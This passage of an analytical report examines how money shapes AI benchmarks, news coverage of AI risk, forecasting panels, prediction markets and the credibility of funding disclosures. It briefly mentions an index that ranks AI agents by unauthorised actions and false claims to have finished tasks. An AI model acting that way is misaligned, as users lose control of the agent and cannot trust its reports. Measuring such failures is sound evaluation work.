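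The researchers also ran a small experiment on the real site, entering the same Cohere model twice under different names. It scored 1,069 points under one name and 1,052 under the other, and four other models ranked between the two copies. Arena replied, correctly, that the margins of error overlapped. With margins of about 21 points on each score, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time.

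But a company that is allowed to keep the higher score benefits from this kind of luck. If it tested 27 identical models with margins this wide and kept the best score, it would gain about 22 points on average, by the same arithmetic as choosing the best of several evaluators' reports.

In a second experiment, two versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them. Luck is a less convincing explanation for that gap, though it cannot be ruled out. If voters really prefer one version, it will keep its advantage however many new votes are cast. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, Arena said that helping models "optimize for millions of people's preferences" was a positive thing.

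That is a fair defence if readers treat the ranking as a measure of popularity. Many treat it as a measure of general ability, and Meta's Llama 4 launch showed how the two can differ. Meta entered a version it had customised to please people, but released a different one for download. Arena changed its rules and said, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made this clearer.

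Companies can also train on the requests that Arena's users type. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4 percent of all Arena's data and Google 19.2 percent. To test the effect of such data, they trained versions of a small model on the same total amount of material, varying the share that came from Arena. Raising that share from zero to 70 percent increased the model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that the result does not show what would happen on the live site, because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge. The result still suggests that a model can get much better at one kind of test without getting much better in general.

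Another disagreement was mostly about definitions. Singh and colleagues put the share of data going to fully open-source models at 8.9 percent, while Arena said that open models accounted for 40.9 percent of its contests. Singh and colleagues counted open-weight models separately, at 29.7 percent. Adding the two shares gives 38.6 percent, close to Arena's figure.

The researchers proposed five changes. The table compares them with the rules that Arena (2026) published a year later.

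| What Singh and colleagues proposed | Arena's rules in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Companies can withdraw unreleased models, and Arena sends them the results privately |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Companies may test several versions, as far as Arena's capacity allows |
| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | Arena may retire models for various reasons, with no such quota |
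| Show models most often where the ranking is least certain | Public models usually have equal chances of appearing, but new and leading ones may appear more |
| List every retired model | Arena keeps a public list |

If a score comes from votes cast before a model's release, Arena also marks it as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. This deals with luck if "enough" is a large number, but the rules do not specify one. A company can still test 27 versions to find the one that Arena's visitors like best. If Arena published how many versions each company had tested, readers could at least judge how hard the company had tried to find a version that visitors liked.

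### Why buyers pay less for evidence about catastrophes

AI developers also pay for comparisons from Design Arena, which ranks models by votes on the designs they produce. The research firm Sacra estimated that Design Arena was earning $60 million a year by July 2026, more than half of Arena's June figure. Most of Design Arena's revenue came from leading AI companies that bought private evaluations, data on people's preferences and tests for launch day.

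Artificial Analysis, which publishes its own benchmark results, also sells to readers. Its *Access the world's leading insights on AI* lists a subscription for small organisations at $417 a month per user, or about $4,000 a year if paid annually, and custom services for large ones. Artificial Analysis does not publish its revenue, but it would need about 25,000 subscribers at the annual price to match Arena's $100 million. One of its early investors was Nat Friedman, who also paid for the pilot of FrontierMath.

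These buyers can keep most of the benefit of what they learn. If a business spends $2 million a year on AI and learns from a comparison that a model 20 percent cheaper would do the same work, it can save $400,000 a year by switching. An AI company that learns which version of its model people prefer can release it and win customers from competitors.

Evidence about a shared catastrophe is subject to the free-rider problem. A report that reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by 1 in 10,000 would be worth $10 million to society, but only $100 to a business that expected to bear one hundred-thousandth of the damage.

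Buyers will pay for evidence about dangers that could hurt them directly. A company that lets an AI agent use its email and files wants to know how often the agent does things nobody authorised. In October 2026 Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models by failures in real sessions with agents, including unauthorised actions and false claims to have finished a task. Some of these failures also matter to people who worry about losing control of AI, so customers may pay for part of the evidence those people want. Arena's customers are unlikely to pay for a test of whether a model could help someone start a pandemic, because they do not expect their own staff to use it that way.

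### Advertisers and bad news

News organisations sell articles to readers and sell those readers' attention to advertisers, and the two groups can want different things. When a car is recalled, for example, drivers want to know about the dangerous fault, but the manufacturer would rather newspapers didn't report it. In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Beattie, Durante and colleagues (2021) compared car makers' advertising in US newspapers with the same papers' coverage of safety recalls. They found that newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years, and that the effect was stronger for more serious recalls. They also found tentative evidence that less coverage led to more deaths on the road.

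The advertising was not randomly assigned, so something else could explain part of the pattern. One obvious candidate is the number of customers a manufacturer has among the readers, but that works in the opposite direction. A manufacturer probably advertises most where it has many customers, and those readers have the most reason to want news of a recall.

Reuter and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Do Ads Influence Editors?*, studied recommendations of mutual funds, which pool many people's savings. They found that three personal finance magazines were more likely to recommend funds whose owners had advertised there. They found no such link in the New York Times or the Wall Street Journal. They allowed for the funds' characteristics, the owners' total advertising spending, and earlier mentions of the funds. The bias seems to have cost readers little, because the funds that the magazines would otherwise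 have recommended did about as well. Advertisers benefited, because favourable mentions attracted investors' money.

An editor can see the financial risk of offending an advertiser without being threatened. Suppose a newspaper earns $300,000 a year from one car maker. If a recall story raises the chance of losing that advertiser by 1 percentage point, the expected loss is $3,000. If the story attracts 20,000 extra page views worth 2 cents each, it earns $400. These numbers are invented, but a large advertiser can easily be worth more to a publisher than the readers of a single article.

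Beattie and colleagues found that competition for readers reduced the bias. A newspaper that ignores a recall may lose readers to another paper that reports it. Competition from online platforms for advertising made the bias worse, presumably because newspapers could less easily replace an advertiser who left.

### Headlines and clicks

Competition for readers can also make coverage more alarming. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) uses experiments that the website Upworthy ran between 2013 and 2015, in which it wrote several headlines for each story and showed them to visitors at random. The data cover 22,743 experiments, about 105,000 versions of stories, and 5.7 million clicks from more than 370 million views.

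For a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3 percent. The average rate was about 1.5 percent, so a negative word brought in roughly 35 more clicks for every 100,000 people who saw the headline. The gain is small for one story, but it gives a site that publishes thousands of stories a steady reason to prefer more negative wording.

Because Upworthy assigned the headlines at random, the experiments give better evidence of cause and effect than the studies of advertising. Words associated with sadness increased clicks, while words associated with fear reduced them, so a headline about how AI could end civilisation might do worse than one about a chatbot that harmed a teenager. But Upworthy was known for uplifting stories, and its readers a decade ago may differ from people who read about AI today.

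Coverage of AI risk faces pressure from both advertisers and audiences. An editor who fears losing an advertiser may put a story about an AI company's failed safety test on an inside page. An editor who needs clicks may report that a model "helps with 3 in every 100 dangerous requests" rather than that it "refuses nearly all of them". No published study appears to have measured either effect on this coverage, so nobody can say which is larger.

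### Publishers' deals with AI companies

AI companies pay many publishers for permission to use their articles in AI products. OpenAI has made agreements with News Corp, the Financial Times, Axel Springer, Condé Nast, The Atlantic and Vox Media, among others. The Wall Street Journal, which News Corp owns, reported in May 2024 that the News Corp agreement could be worth more than $250 million over five years. That averages about $50 million a year, around half a percent of News Corp's revenue at the time. A smaller publisher may depend much more on such a deal. In January 2025 OpenAI also agreed to help Axios pay for new local newsletters in four more American cities.

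These deals have not stopped the publishers from printing stories critical of OpenAI. Condé Nast signed its agreement in August 2024, and in December 2025 its magazine WIRED reported a complaint that OpenAI's economic research team had become an advocacy arm. The Financial Times reported in April 2025, a year after its own agreement, that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. But these stories are poor evidence about whether editors shortened others or never assigned them.

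A publisher can have reasons to criticize one AI company and favor another. The New York Times has been suing OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles since December 2023, and in 2025 it licensed its work to Amazon. A reader could suspect it of being too hard on OpenAI and too easy on Amazon. The newspaper mentions the lawsuit in its articles about OpenAI, so readers can at least consider it when judging the coverage.

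Researchers could test whether deals with OpenAI affect how publishers cover it, because publishers signed at different times and announced the dates. They could count each publisher's critical stories about OpenAI before and after its deal, then compare the change with the change at publishers without a deal and with the change in the same publisher's critical coverage of other AI companies. OpenAI's conduct in a given month would affect coverage at every publisher, so it would not bias the comparison between publishers. No such study appears to exist.

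### What subscribers want to read

Subscriptions protect writers from pressure by advertisers but make them depend on readers. In *What Drives Media Slant?* (2010), Gentzkow and Shapiro compared the language of US daily newspapers with that of Republicans and Democrats in Congress. Readers preferred papers that shared their politics, and this preference accounted for about 20 percent of the variation in political slant between papers, far more than the owner's identity did. If newsletters about AI work the same way, a newsletter's slant will depend more on its subscribers than on its owner.

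A newsletter on Substack with 1,000 subscribers paying $10 a month brings in $120,000 a year, or $108,000 after the platform's 10 percent fee. Its author may have become known for predicting disaster, or for mocking people who do. If the author changes their mind and 15 percent of subscribers leave, the author loses about $16,000 a year. New subscribers may replace them, but the author cannot know that in advance.

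Some subscribers want accurate analysis more than analysis they agree with. An investor who pays for analysis of the AI industry loses money if it is wrong, and so has a reason to cancel after a wrong prediction. Subscribers can soon check a prediction about next year's chip sales, but they would have to wait years to check a warning about a catastrophe in 2035. As with advertising, there is a lack of evidence that subscribers have changed what AI newsletters conclude about risk.

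### Donors who pay journalists and video makers

Most newsrooms can't afford a reporter who covers only AI, and donors have offered to pay. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, trains journalists, supports them while they work at established news organisations, and gives grants for particular stories. It also publishes Transformer. Its funders have included Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI development.

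In late 2025 the news site Semafor reported that OpenAI had complained to NBC News about working with a Tarbell fellow, because some of Tarbell's money came from OpenAI's critics. According to Tarbell, its funders have no say over what its journalists write, and the newsrooms that host them edit their work.

Both sides have a point. A donor that cannot see a story before publication cannot make it more or less critical, and NBC's editors have their own reputation to protect. But the donor has influenced what NBC covers, because a newsroom with an extra reporter on AI will run more stories about AI. Those stories may all be accurate, and an AI company may dislike them for that reason. OpenAI also has an interest in discrediting reporters who investigate it, and it pays publishers itself.

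A single newsroom can receive money linked to competing AI companies. Vox's parent company has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, and Vox's Future Perfect section, which often writes about AI risk, has received money from a foundation whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic. Vox discloses both facts in relevant articles. To judge their combined effect, a reader would have to weigh OpenAI's payments against the donor's stake in Anthropic.

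FLI also pays people outside newsrooms through its Digital Media Accelerator, which funds videos, podcasts and other work by creators who want to explain AI and its dangers to their audiences. FLI states the themes it is looking for, and its own views are well known. In October 2025 it organised a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Much of FLI's money came from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum.

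Paying for stated themes is more open than hoping grantees will guess them, but it also gives FLI more influence over the content than a donor has over a reporter at NBC. A creator who doubts that AI is dangerous is unlikely to apply, and one who comes to doubt it halfway through a series has a reason to keep quiet until the last payment. No editor reviews the videos before the audience sees them. American rules on paid endorsements mainly cover products and services, so a creator may have no clear legal duty to say who paid for a video about an idea.

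Many of the creators published for years before they took any money, so researchers could use their archives to compare what they said about AI before, during and after a grant. They could then compare this with what similar creators who never had a grant said over the same period. Views and watch time are the easiest figures for creators and their funders to collect, but they would show only how many people had heard the message.

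## Who pays for forecasts of AI risk, and does market money make them more accurate?

Anyone can score a forecast once its deadline has passed, so a payer can reward forecasters for being right, whatever the answer is. Nobody scores newspaper articles or videos about AI this way. Expert panels can reward accuracy with scores, and prediction markets do it through bets, with people trading contracts that pay out if an event happens.

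### Donors, customers and traders

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a nonprofit that surveys experts and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier forecasting tournaments. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, according to FRI's *Advancing the science of forecasting*. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, announced about $17.5 million for FRI: $6.3 million in *Forecasting Research Institute — Science of Forecasting*, $1.1 million in *Forecasting Research Institute — AI Progress Forecasting Panel* and $10.1 million in *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* (2025).

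FRI also works in private. In *Comment on Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop*, its chief executive writes that FRI has informed AI companies' policies on scaling up their models and has done research that Coefficient commissioned to guide its grants. FRI can publish little about its influence and shares the details mainly with its funders, so the public, unlike those funders, can't judge whether that work was useful.

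Metaculus runs a website where anyone can forecast world events. In 2022 it became a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as owners (Metaculus, 2022). It received $2.75 million in April 2024, according to Open Philanthropy's *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)* (2024). It also sells forecasts and tournaments to organisations, which can pick the topic.

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes human abilities within a few years. The project gets most of its money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and one major individual donor, whom it does not name. Investors also pay for forecasts, for example by commissioning research from Epoch AI.

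Kalshi and Polymarket, prediction markets where people bet real money, have each raised billions of dollars from investors. In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, a former number-one forecaster on Manifold, where people bet play money, estimates that donors linked to effective altruism have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting and that prediction markets trade about $500 billion a year. The trading figure counts the same money each time it changes hands, but the markets are still far larger than anything donors pay for.

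### How scores and bets reward accuracy

A common score for forecasts is the Brier score, (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. If a forecaster believes the probability is q but states p, the expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p equals q, so the best strategy is to be honest. Someone who believes that a cyberattack has a 15 percent chance of happening expects a score of 0.1275 for saying so, and a worse score of 0.19 for saying 40 percent to get attention. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

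The Brier score gives a much weaker reward for accuracy about rare events. If the true risk of a disaster is 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.1 percent is too low by a factor of ten but worsens their expected score by only 0.000081. At $1,000 a point, that error costs the forecaster about 8 cents on average.

Prizes can remove the incentive to report honest probabilities. Witkowski and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, point out that most real competitions reward only the top-ranked forecasters instead of paying everyone by score. Suppose 100 people all believe that the cyberattack has a 15 percent chance, and the best score wins $1,000. If 99 of them say 15 percent, the last one can say 0 percent and win the prize 85 percent of the time. Luck matters less across many questions, but a forecaster who is behind still has a reason to exaggerate.

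In a prediction market, the reward comes from other traders. Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. A trader who thinks the event has a 40 percent chance expects to make 10 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up until traders no longer expect a profit, so people often read the price as a probability.

### Who writes the question?

Whether forecasters are scored or place bets, they answer questions that someone else has written. Metaculus' *Predictions as Public Works Project* acknowledges that a trustworthy forecast is of little use if it answers the wrong question. The payer can influence which question is asked, and small differences in wording can change what the forecast means.

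In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. FRI first reported that the average expert saw a 23 percent chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question had asked what share of the panel would say in 2030 that rapid progress best described the world. Someone who was certain that 23 percent of the panel would say this, and certain that those panelists would be wrong, would also have answered 23 percent. After critics pointed this out, FRI corrected the report and *Introducing LEAP*.

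FRI also had a dispute about framing in February 2026, when it summarised the panel's views on when AI would beat superforecasters at FRI's forecasting benchmark. Good Judgment complained in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) that the summary left out nuance in the full report. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work, so it has a reason to dislike headlines about AI replacing them.

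The definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) matters just as much. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that beats a 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent or more of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. In a footnote, AGI instead has to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work.

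The median expert thought that AGI, if it came this century, would arrive in 2050, which was 24 years away. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047, also 24 years away. Forecasters have long tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), and if they keep moving the date back, they will never be scored on it.

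METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete. In the spring of 2026, traders on Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI* gave it an 89 percent chance of passing 20 hours. But METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the bet depends partly on whether METR publishes a figure it doesn't trust.

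The same market put a 97 percent chance on Jensen Huang "continuously" remaining Nvidia's chief executive all year. NPR's *Trump claims credit as Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia* (2026) reports that Huang resigned in November and returned within two weeks. The answer is therefore no, because the question included the word "continuously". This single miss is weak evidence about the market's accuracy, since 3 in 100 forecasts made at 97 percent should fail.

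### Forecasts that have come due

In 2022, FRI's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity. In the original results, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, and the median AI expert put it at 3 percent. Nobody can score those forecasts yet, but 38 of the tournament's 172 questions have reached their resolution dates.

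The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of that progress, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 percent, and experts 24.6 percent. The four measures probably rose together because the same models improved on all of them, so this is closer to one large surprise than four separate ones. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they had not underestimated technology in general.

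Later forecasts did better on some measures. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers to a survey with what happened. The table shows some of these comparisons.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025? | Superforecasters 2.3%, experts 8.6% | Yes |
| Best score on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, in 2025 | 62% | 82% |
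| Best score on OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, in 2025 | 60% | 72.6% |
| Best score on FrontierMath in 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Longest software task AI can do 80% of the time by the end of 2026 | Experts 3.4 hours, superforecasters 3.5 | 3.1 hours by 8 May |
| Will AI substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040? | Experts 60% | Yes, in November 2026 |

The forecast for FrontierMath was almost exact, although the benchmark turned out to be full of errors. The worst miss in that survey was on Cybench, the test most closely related to a danger. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters also underestimated AI companies' revenue growth in 2025 and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

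The last row comes from LEAP's 2025 surveys. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) describes how the mathematician Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved one of the seven prize problems, 14 years before the panel's deadline. An expert who said 60 percent gets a Brier score of 0.16. A quarter of the experts said 81 percent or more, which scores 0.04 or better, and another quarter said 30 percent or less, which scores 0.49 or worse.

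In FRI's tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about long-term risk. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, though combining their answers improved accuracy considerably. Readers can use accuracy scores to check forecasts about next year's benchmarks, but so far the scores give them little help in choosing between extinction estimates of 0.38 percent and 3 percent.

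None of these forecasts came from a real-money market, and no published study appears to have compared such markets with expert panels on the same questions about AI catastrophe. The payoffs from long-term bets suggest that money would improve forecasts of AI catastrophe much less than it improves forecasts of elections or football.

### A bet on the next ten years

Suppose a contract pays $1 in ten years if AI has caused no catastrophe by then, and it sells for $0.90. The price seems to imply a 10 percent risk. A trader who knows that there will be no catastrophe can buy the contract and be sure of a profit, but the annual return is only

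(1 / 0.90)^(1/10) − 1 = 1.06%.

Over ten years, a safe bond paying 4 percent a year would turn the same $0.90 into $1.33, so the trader should buy the bond even though the contract's price is wrong. The contract becomes the better investment only below $0.68, the sum that grows to $1 in ten years at 4 percent. A price that implies a risk of up to 32 percent can therefore persist even if the true risk is near zero.

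Every such contract needs someone on the other side, who pays $0.10 to receive $1 if a catastrophe happens. Together the two traders lock up $1 for ten years and get back $1. For both to expect more than they would earn from the bond, their estimates of the risk must differ by at least 1.04¹⁰ − 1, or 48 percentage points. Someone who thinks the risk is zero can trade only with people who think it is at least 48 percent. With so few possible trades, the displayed price may come from a handful of people who bet for fun or to make a point.

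A trader can sell before the ten years are up. If the price rose to $0.94 within a year, the return would be 4.4 percent, but that depends on other traders changing their minds. Paying interest on staked money, as Kalshi has done, is a better solution. At 4 percent interest, the buyer of the $0.90 contract would end up with $1.43, more than the bond would pay, so traders would have a reason to correct the price.

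Paying interest on traders' money doesn't help a market price the risk of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect on a winning bet. A contract that pays $1 if humanity dies out is never worth anything to its owner, so its price should fall to zero even if the risk is 20 percent. Smaller disasters have a lesser effect. If a catastrophe has an even chance of also destroying the exchange, a bet on it is worth half as much. Locking up traders' money can make a market overstate a distant risk, but the difficulty of collecting makes it understate the worst risks.

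### Fees, popular questions and inside information

Fees further reduce the already poor return on a long bet. If the exchange charged 1 cent for the $0.90 contract, the return for a trader who was certain to win would fall from 1.06 to 0.95 percent a year. Fees also give the exchange a reason to prefer questions that settle quickly. A trader who puts $100 into a ten-year contract and holds it pays one fee in a decade, while a trader who bets $100 on the price of Bitcoin every five minutes can pay 288 fees in a day.

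One critic of forecasting complains in an essay that prediction markets mainly produce odds on basketball players' statistics and five-minute moves in Bitcoin. The critic argues that if markets were a good source of useful information, more money would go to forecasting teams or to subsidies for important questions, and less to building platforms.

Questions about AI also attract traders, but many concern company news. Manifold's list for 2026 includes whether Anthropic will release Claude 5 and whether OpenAI will put advertisements in ChatGPT. Some employees already know the answers to questions like these. In a real-money market, an employee who knew that a launch was a week away could buy $3,000 of contracts at $0.30 each and collect $10,000.

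That trade would make the price more accurate, but only about something the public was going to learn within days. The losers might also stop trading, which would make the market less informative about everything else. Trades by people who can affect the outcome are more worrying. A manager who has bet on a March launch has a reason not to delay it for another safety test. Researchers who see unreleased models face a related problem, and METR warns its staff in its secrecy rules that public forecasts can leak what they know.

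### Can donors fix the market?

A donor who wants a more accurate market price on a question few people trade can subsidise the market. In one well-known design, the donor funds an automatic trader. Anyone who trades with it to raise the probability from p to r wins b × ln(r/p) if the event happens and loses b × ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) if it doesn't, where b sets the size of the subsidy. These payoffs follow a proper scoring rule. If the market opens at 50 percent, the donor can lose at most b × ln 2, or $6,931 when b is $10,000.

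Manifund reported in November 2026 that donors on Lightcone Commons had decided to grant Manifold $275,000. That would cover about 40 subsidies of this size. But Manifold's users bet play money, and Manifund does not say what the grant is for, so it may just pay to keep the site running.

Even a real subsidy would give traders little reason to correct the price of the ten-year contract. With b at $10,000, a trader who correctly moved "no catastrophe" from 90 to 99 percent would tie up $23,026 and win $953. That 4.1 percent return would be excellent if the question settled next month, but over ten years the bond would earn $11,058. The donor would have to add about $10,100 to make the correction worthwhile.

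FRI's chief executive argues that markets give poor incentives for long-run and low-probability forecasts and discourage traders from explaining their reasoning, so paying experts directly is often more useful. FRI competes with markets for donors' money, but the arithmetic supports it on this point. A donor can also ask a panel how much a particular safeguard would reduce a risk. Policymakers often need to know this, and markets are badly suited to answering it.

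Paying experts directly does not settle how to reward them for answers that nobody can check for decades. One attempt to solve this is LEAP's question about what the panel will say in 2030, which FRI can score that year however vague "rapid progress" is. But it rewards people for predicting their colleagues' opinions, which may be wrong.

### Do alarming forecasts bring in money?

*AI 2027* is the clearest case of an alarming forecast that preceded large donations. It came out in April 2025 and drew about a million visitors to its website and an article in the New York Times. By September its authors had received $1.44 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $3.05 million from private donors (AI Futures Project, 2025). They had asked for between $1.9 million and $4.7 million.

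Some donors said they supported the group partly because of the scenario's reception. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who made a token donation, praised the scenario's quality and the attention it had received, but said it was "substantially faster than I predict". So a forecast can attract money from someone who thinks its dates are wrong. The group considered writing another ending with a later date to show that it was not confident that AGI would arrive by 2027, but people who know only the scenario's title will still associate it with that year.

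This doesn't show that alarm caused the donations. The group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, had published a well-regarded forecast of AI progress in 2021, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor was already worried about AI. A carefully argued scenario with a reassuring ending might have raised as much money, though probably not from the same people.

FRI is a strong counterexample to the idea that funding biases forecasts toward the donor's views. Its superforecasters estimated a much lower risk of extinction than many people in AI safety do, and one commenter called their estimate "ludicrous". Yet Open Philanthropy, which had made AI risk one of its main causes, gave FRI another $10.1 million in February 2025, after those results were public. The forecasters in FRI's tournament also underestimated AI progress, whereas people trying to please a donor who feared rapid progress would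 be expected to overestimate it.

Reassuring forecasts may have buyers too. If a respected panel says an AI company's safeguards cut the risk of biological attack, the company can use that to defend a release. FRI has advised on such safeguards, but the details are confidential, so outsiders can't compare its private advice with its public forecasts.

LEAP offers some evidence on whether people's employers affect their forecasts. FRI compared computer scientists, economists, policy experts and AI industry employees, and found significant differences in 32 of 408 comparisons. Chance would produce about 20, so there may be small differences, though the comparisons overlap too much for a simple test. Only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at leading AI companies, so the comparisons could miss an effect specific to employees of those companies.

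The heads of those companies expect much faster progress than the panel does. In January 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted AI that was "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. Such a forecast can both attract investors and frighten regulators. Nobody can give it a Brier score, because there is no agreed test for "almost all things".

Donors' interest in forecasting has meanwhile narrowed towards AI. Coefficient Giving closed its separate forecasting fund on 30 March 2026 and now makes its main forecasting grants through other funds, such as its AI fund. EA Funds, which manages donations for several causes, also says its new Transformative AI Fund will support forecasting. A forecaster who concludes that AI is less dangerous than people think may now have to seek their next grant from a programme meant to deal with that danger.

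## How does funding change whom people believe?

Funding can bias a finding, and learning who paid for it can change whether readers believe it, but either can happen without the other. Suppose an AI company publishes the best of five test results, which shows its model refusing 92.3 percent of dangerous requests, when the true rate is 90 percent. A reader who subtracts 5 points because the company paid for the test will estimate 87.3 percent. That is 2.7 points too low, a slightly larger error than the 2.3 points by which the published figure is too high.

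When a reader lowers a published figure to correct for bias, the remaining error is the actual bias minus the amount taken off. Readers can learn from a funding disclosure that the figure may be biased, but not by how much.

### How doctors react to a funding disclosure

In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Kesselheim, Robertson and colleagues sent summaries of trials of three invented drugs to 503 American specialists in internal medicine, of whom 269 responded. The researchers randomly varied the quality of each trial, such as its size, its length and whether it was blinded. They also varied the funding disclosure, which named a drug company, the National Institutes of Health (the US government's medical research agency) or no funder. The doctors rated how rigorous each trial was, how confident they were in the results and how willing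 they would be to prescribe the drug.

Trial quality had the largest effect on whether doctors were willing to prescribe a drug. The odds were about three times as high after a high-quality trial as after a medium-quality one. Disclosing company funding cut the odds by about a third compared with no disclosure, and by about half compared with disclosing NIH funding. So if 50 in 100 doctors were willing to prescribe a drug after an NIH-funded trial, about 34 would be willing after the same trial funded by a company.

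Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012) that doctors marked down good and bad industry trials by similar amounts. This worried the researchers, who thought rigour should count for more than funding (Petrie-Flom Center, 2012). But doctors reading a summary of one excellent trial can't tell whether the company ran four others and withheld the results. Withheld results probably explain most of the sponsorship effect in psychiatric drug trials. NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) defends the doctors.

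Readers are probably right to trust a trial less when a company funds it, but they should discount a large trial less than a small one. Chance affects the results of large trials less, so a company gains less by picking the best of several.

The doctors knew that the trials were invented and that the study was about funding, so some may have tried to appear suspicious. Other experiments had different results on how much a declared financial interest lowers readers' trust. *Knowledge of ghostwriting and financial conflicts-of-interest reduces the perceived credibility* describes one in which readers of the medical journal BMJ found an article less believable if its authors declared that they worked for a drug company. But *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* found no evidence of a large effect on general practitioners' confidence.

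*The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (2019) reports that a funding disclosure made no difference to how Dutch psychiatrists rated a trial of an invented antipsychotic, despite their stated attitudes to drug companies. Psychiatrists who had received money from drug companies or visits from their sales staff found the trial more credible. People's general opinions of industry money may therefore not predict well how they judge a particular result.

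### When disclosure makes advice worse

A disclosure can also change what the adviser tells people. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested this with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), and Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same title gives the details.

The participants were 147 students. Advisers examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. Estimators read the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed. All estimators earned more for accurate guesses. Some advisers also earned more when the estimator guessed accurately, but others earned more when the estimator guessed too high. Some of the estimators paired with this second group saw a note disclosing the incentive in large bold type under the advice. The table gives averages for six jars, whose true values averaged $18.16.

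| | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per jar | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

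Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4.00, but people discounted those suggestions by only $2.47 more, and even that increase could have been chance. Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice to make up for the discounting they expect, and they may feel freer to mislead once they have given a warning.

The experiment had a flaw, because the students tended to undervalue the jars and exaggerated advice partly corrected this. With disclosure, the average guess was only two cents from the truth, and the larger errors came from guesses being more scattered.

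Cain therefore ran a second experiment with 261 people, using the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which people could judge better. The true prices averaged about $190,000. Advisers who gained from high guesses suggested $236,137 on average when nobody disclosed this incentive, and $255,394 when they had to write out the disclosure by hand. Disclosure raised the exaggeration from 24 to 34 percent.

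In another of Cain's experiments, 112 students estimated figures such as the population of the United States after seeing a suggested answer that was 50 percent too high or too low. Warning them that someone had chosen the number to mislead them made no significant difference, and their answers still moved towards it.

Later work found some ways to limit the damage. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it beside unbiased advice. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give readers this kind of comparison. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy repeated the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had reputations to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make matters worse, but may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

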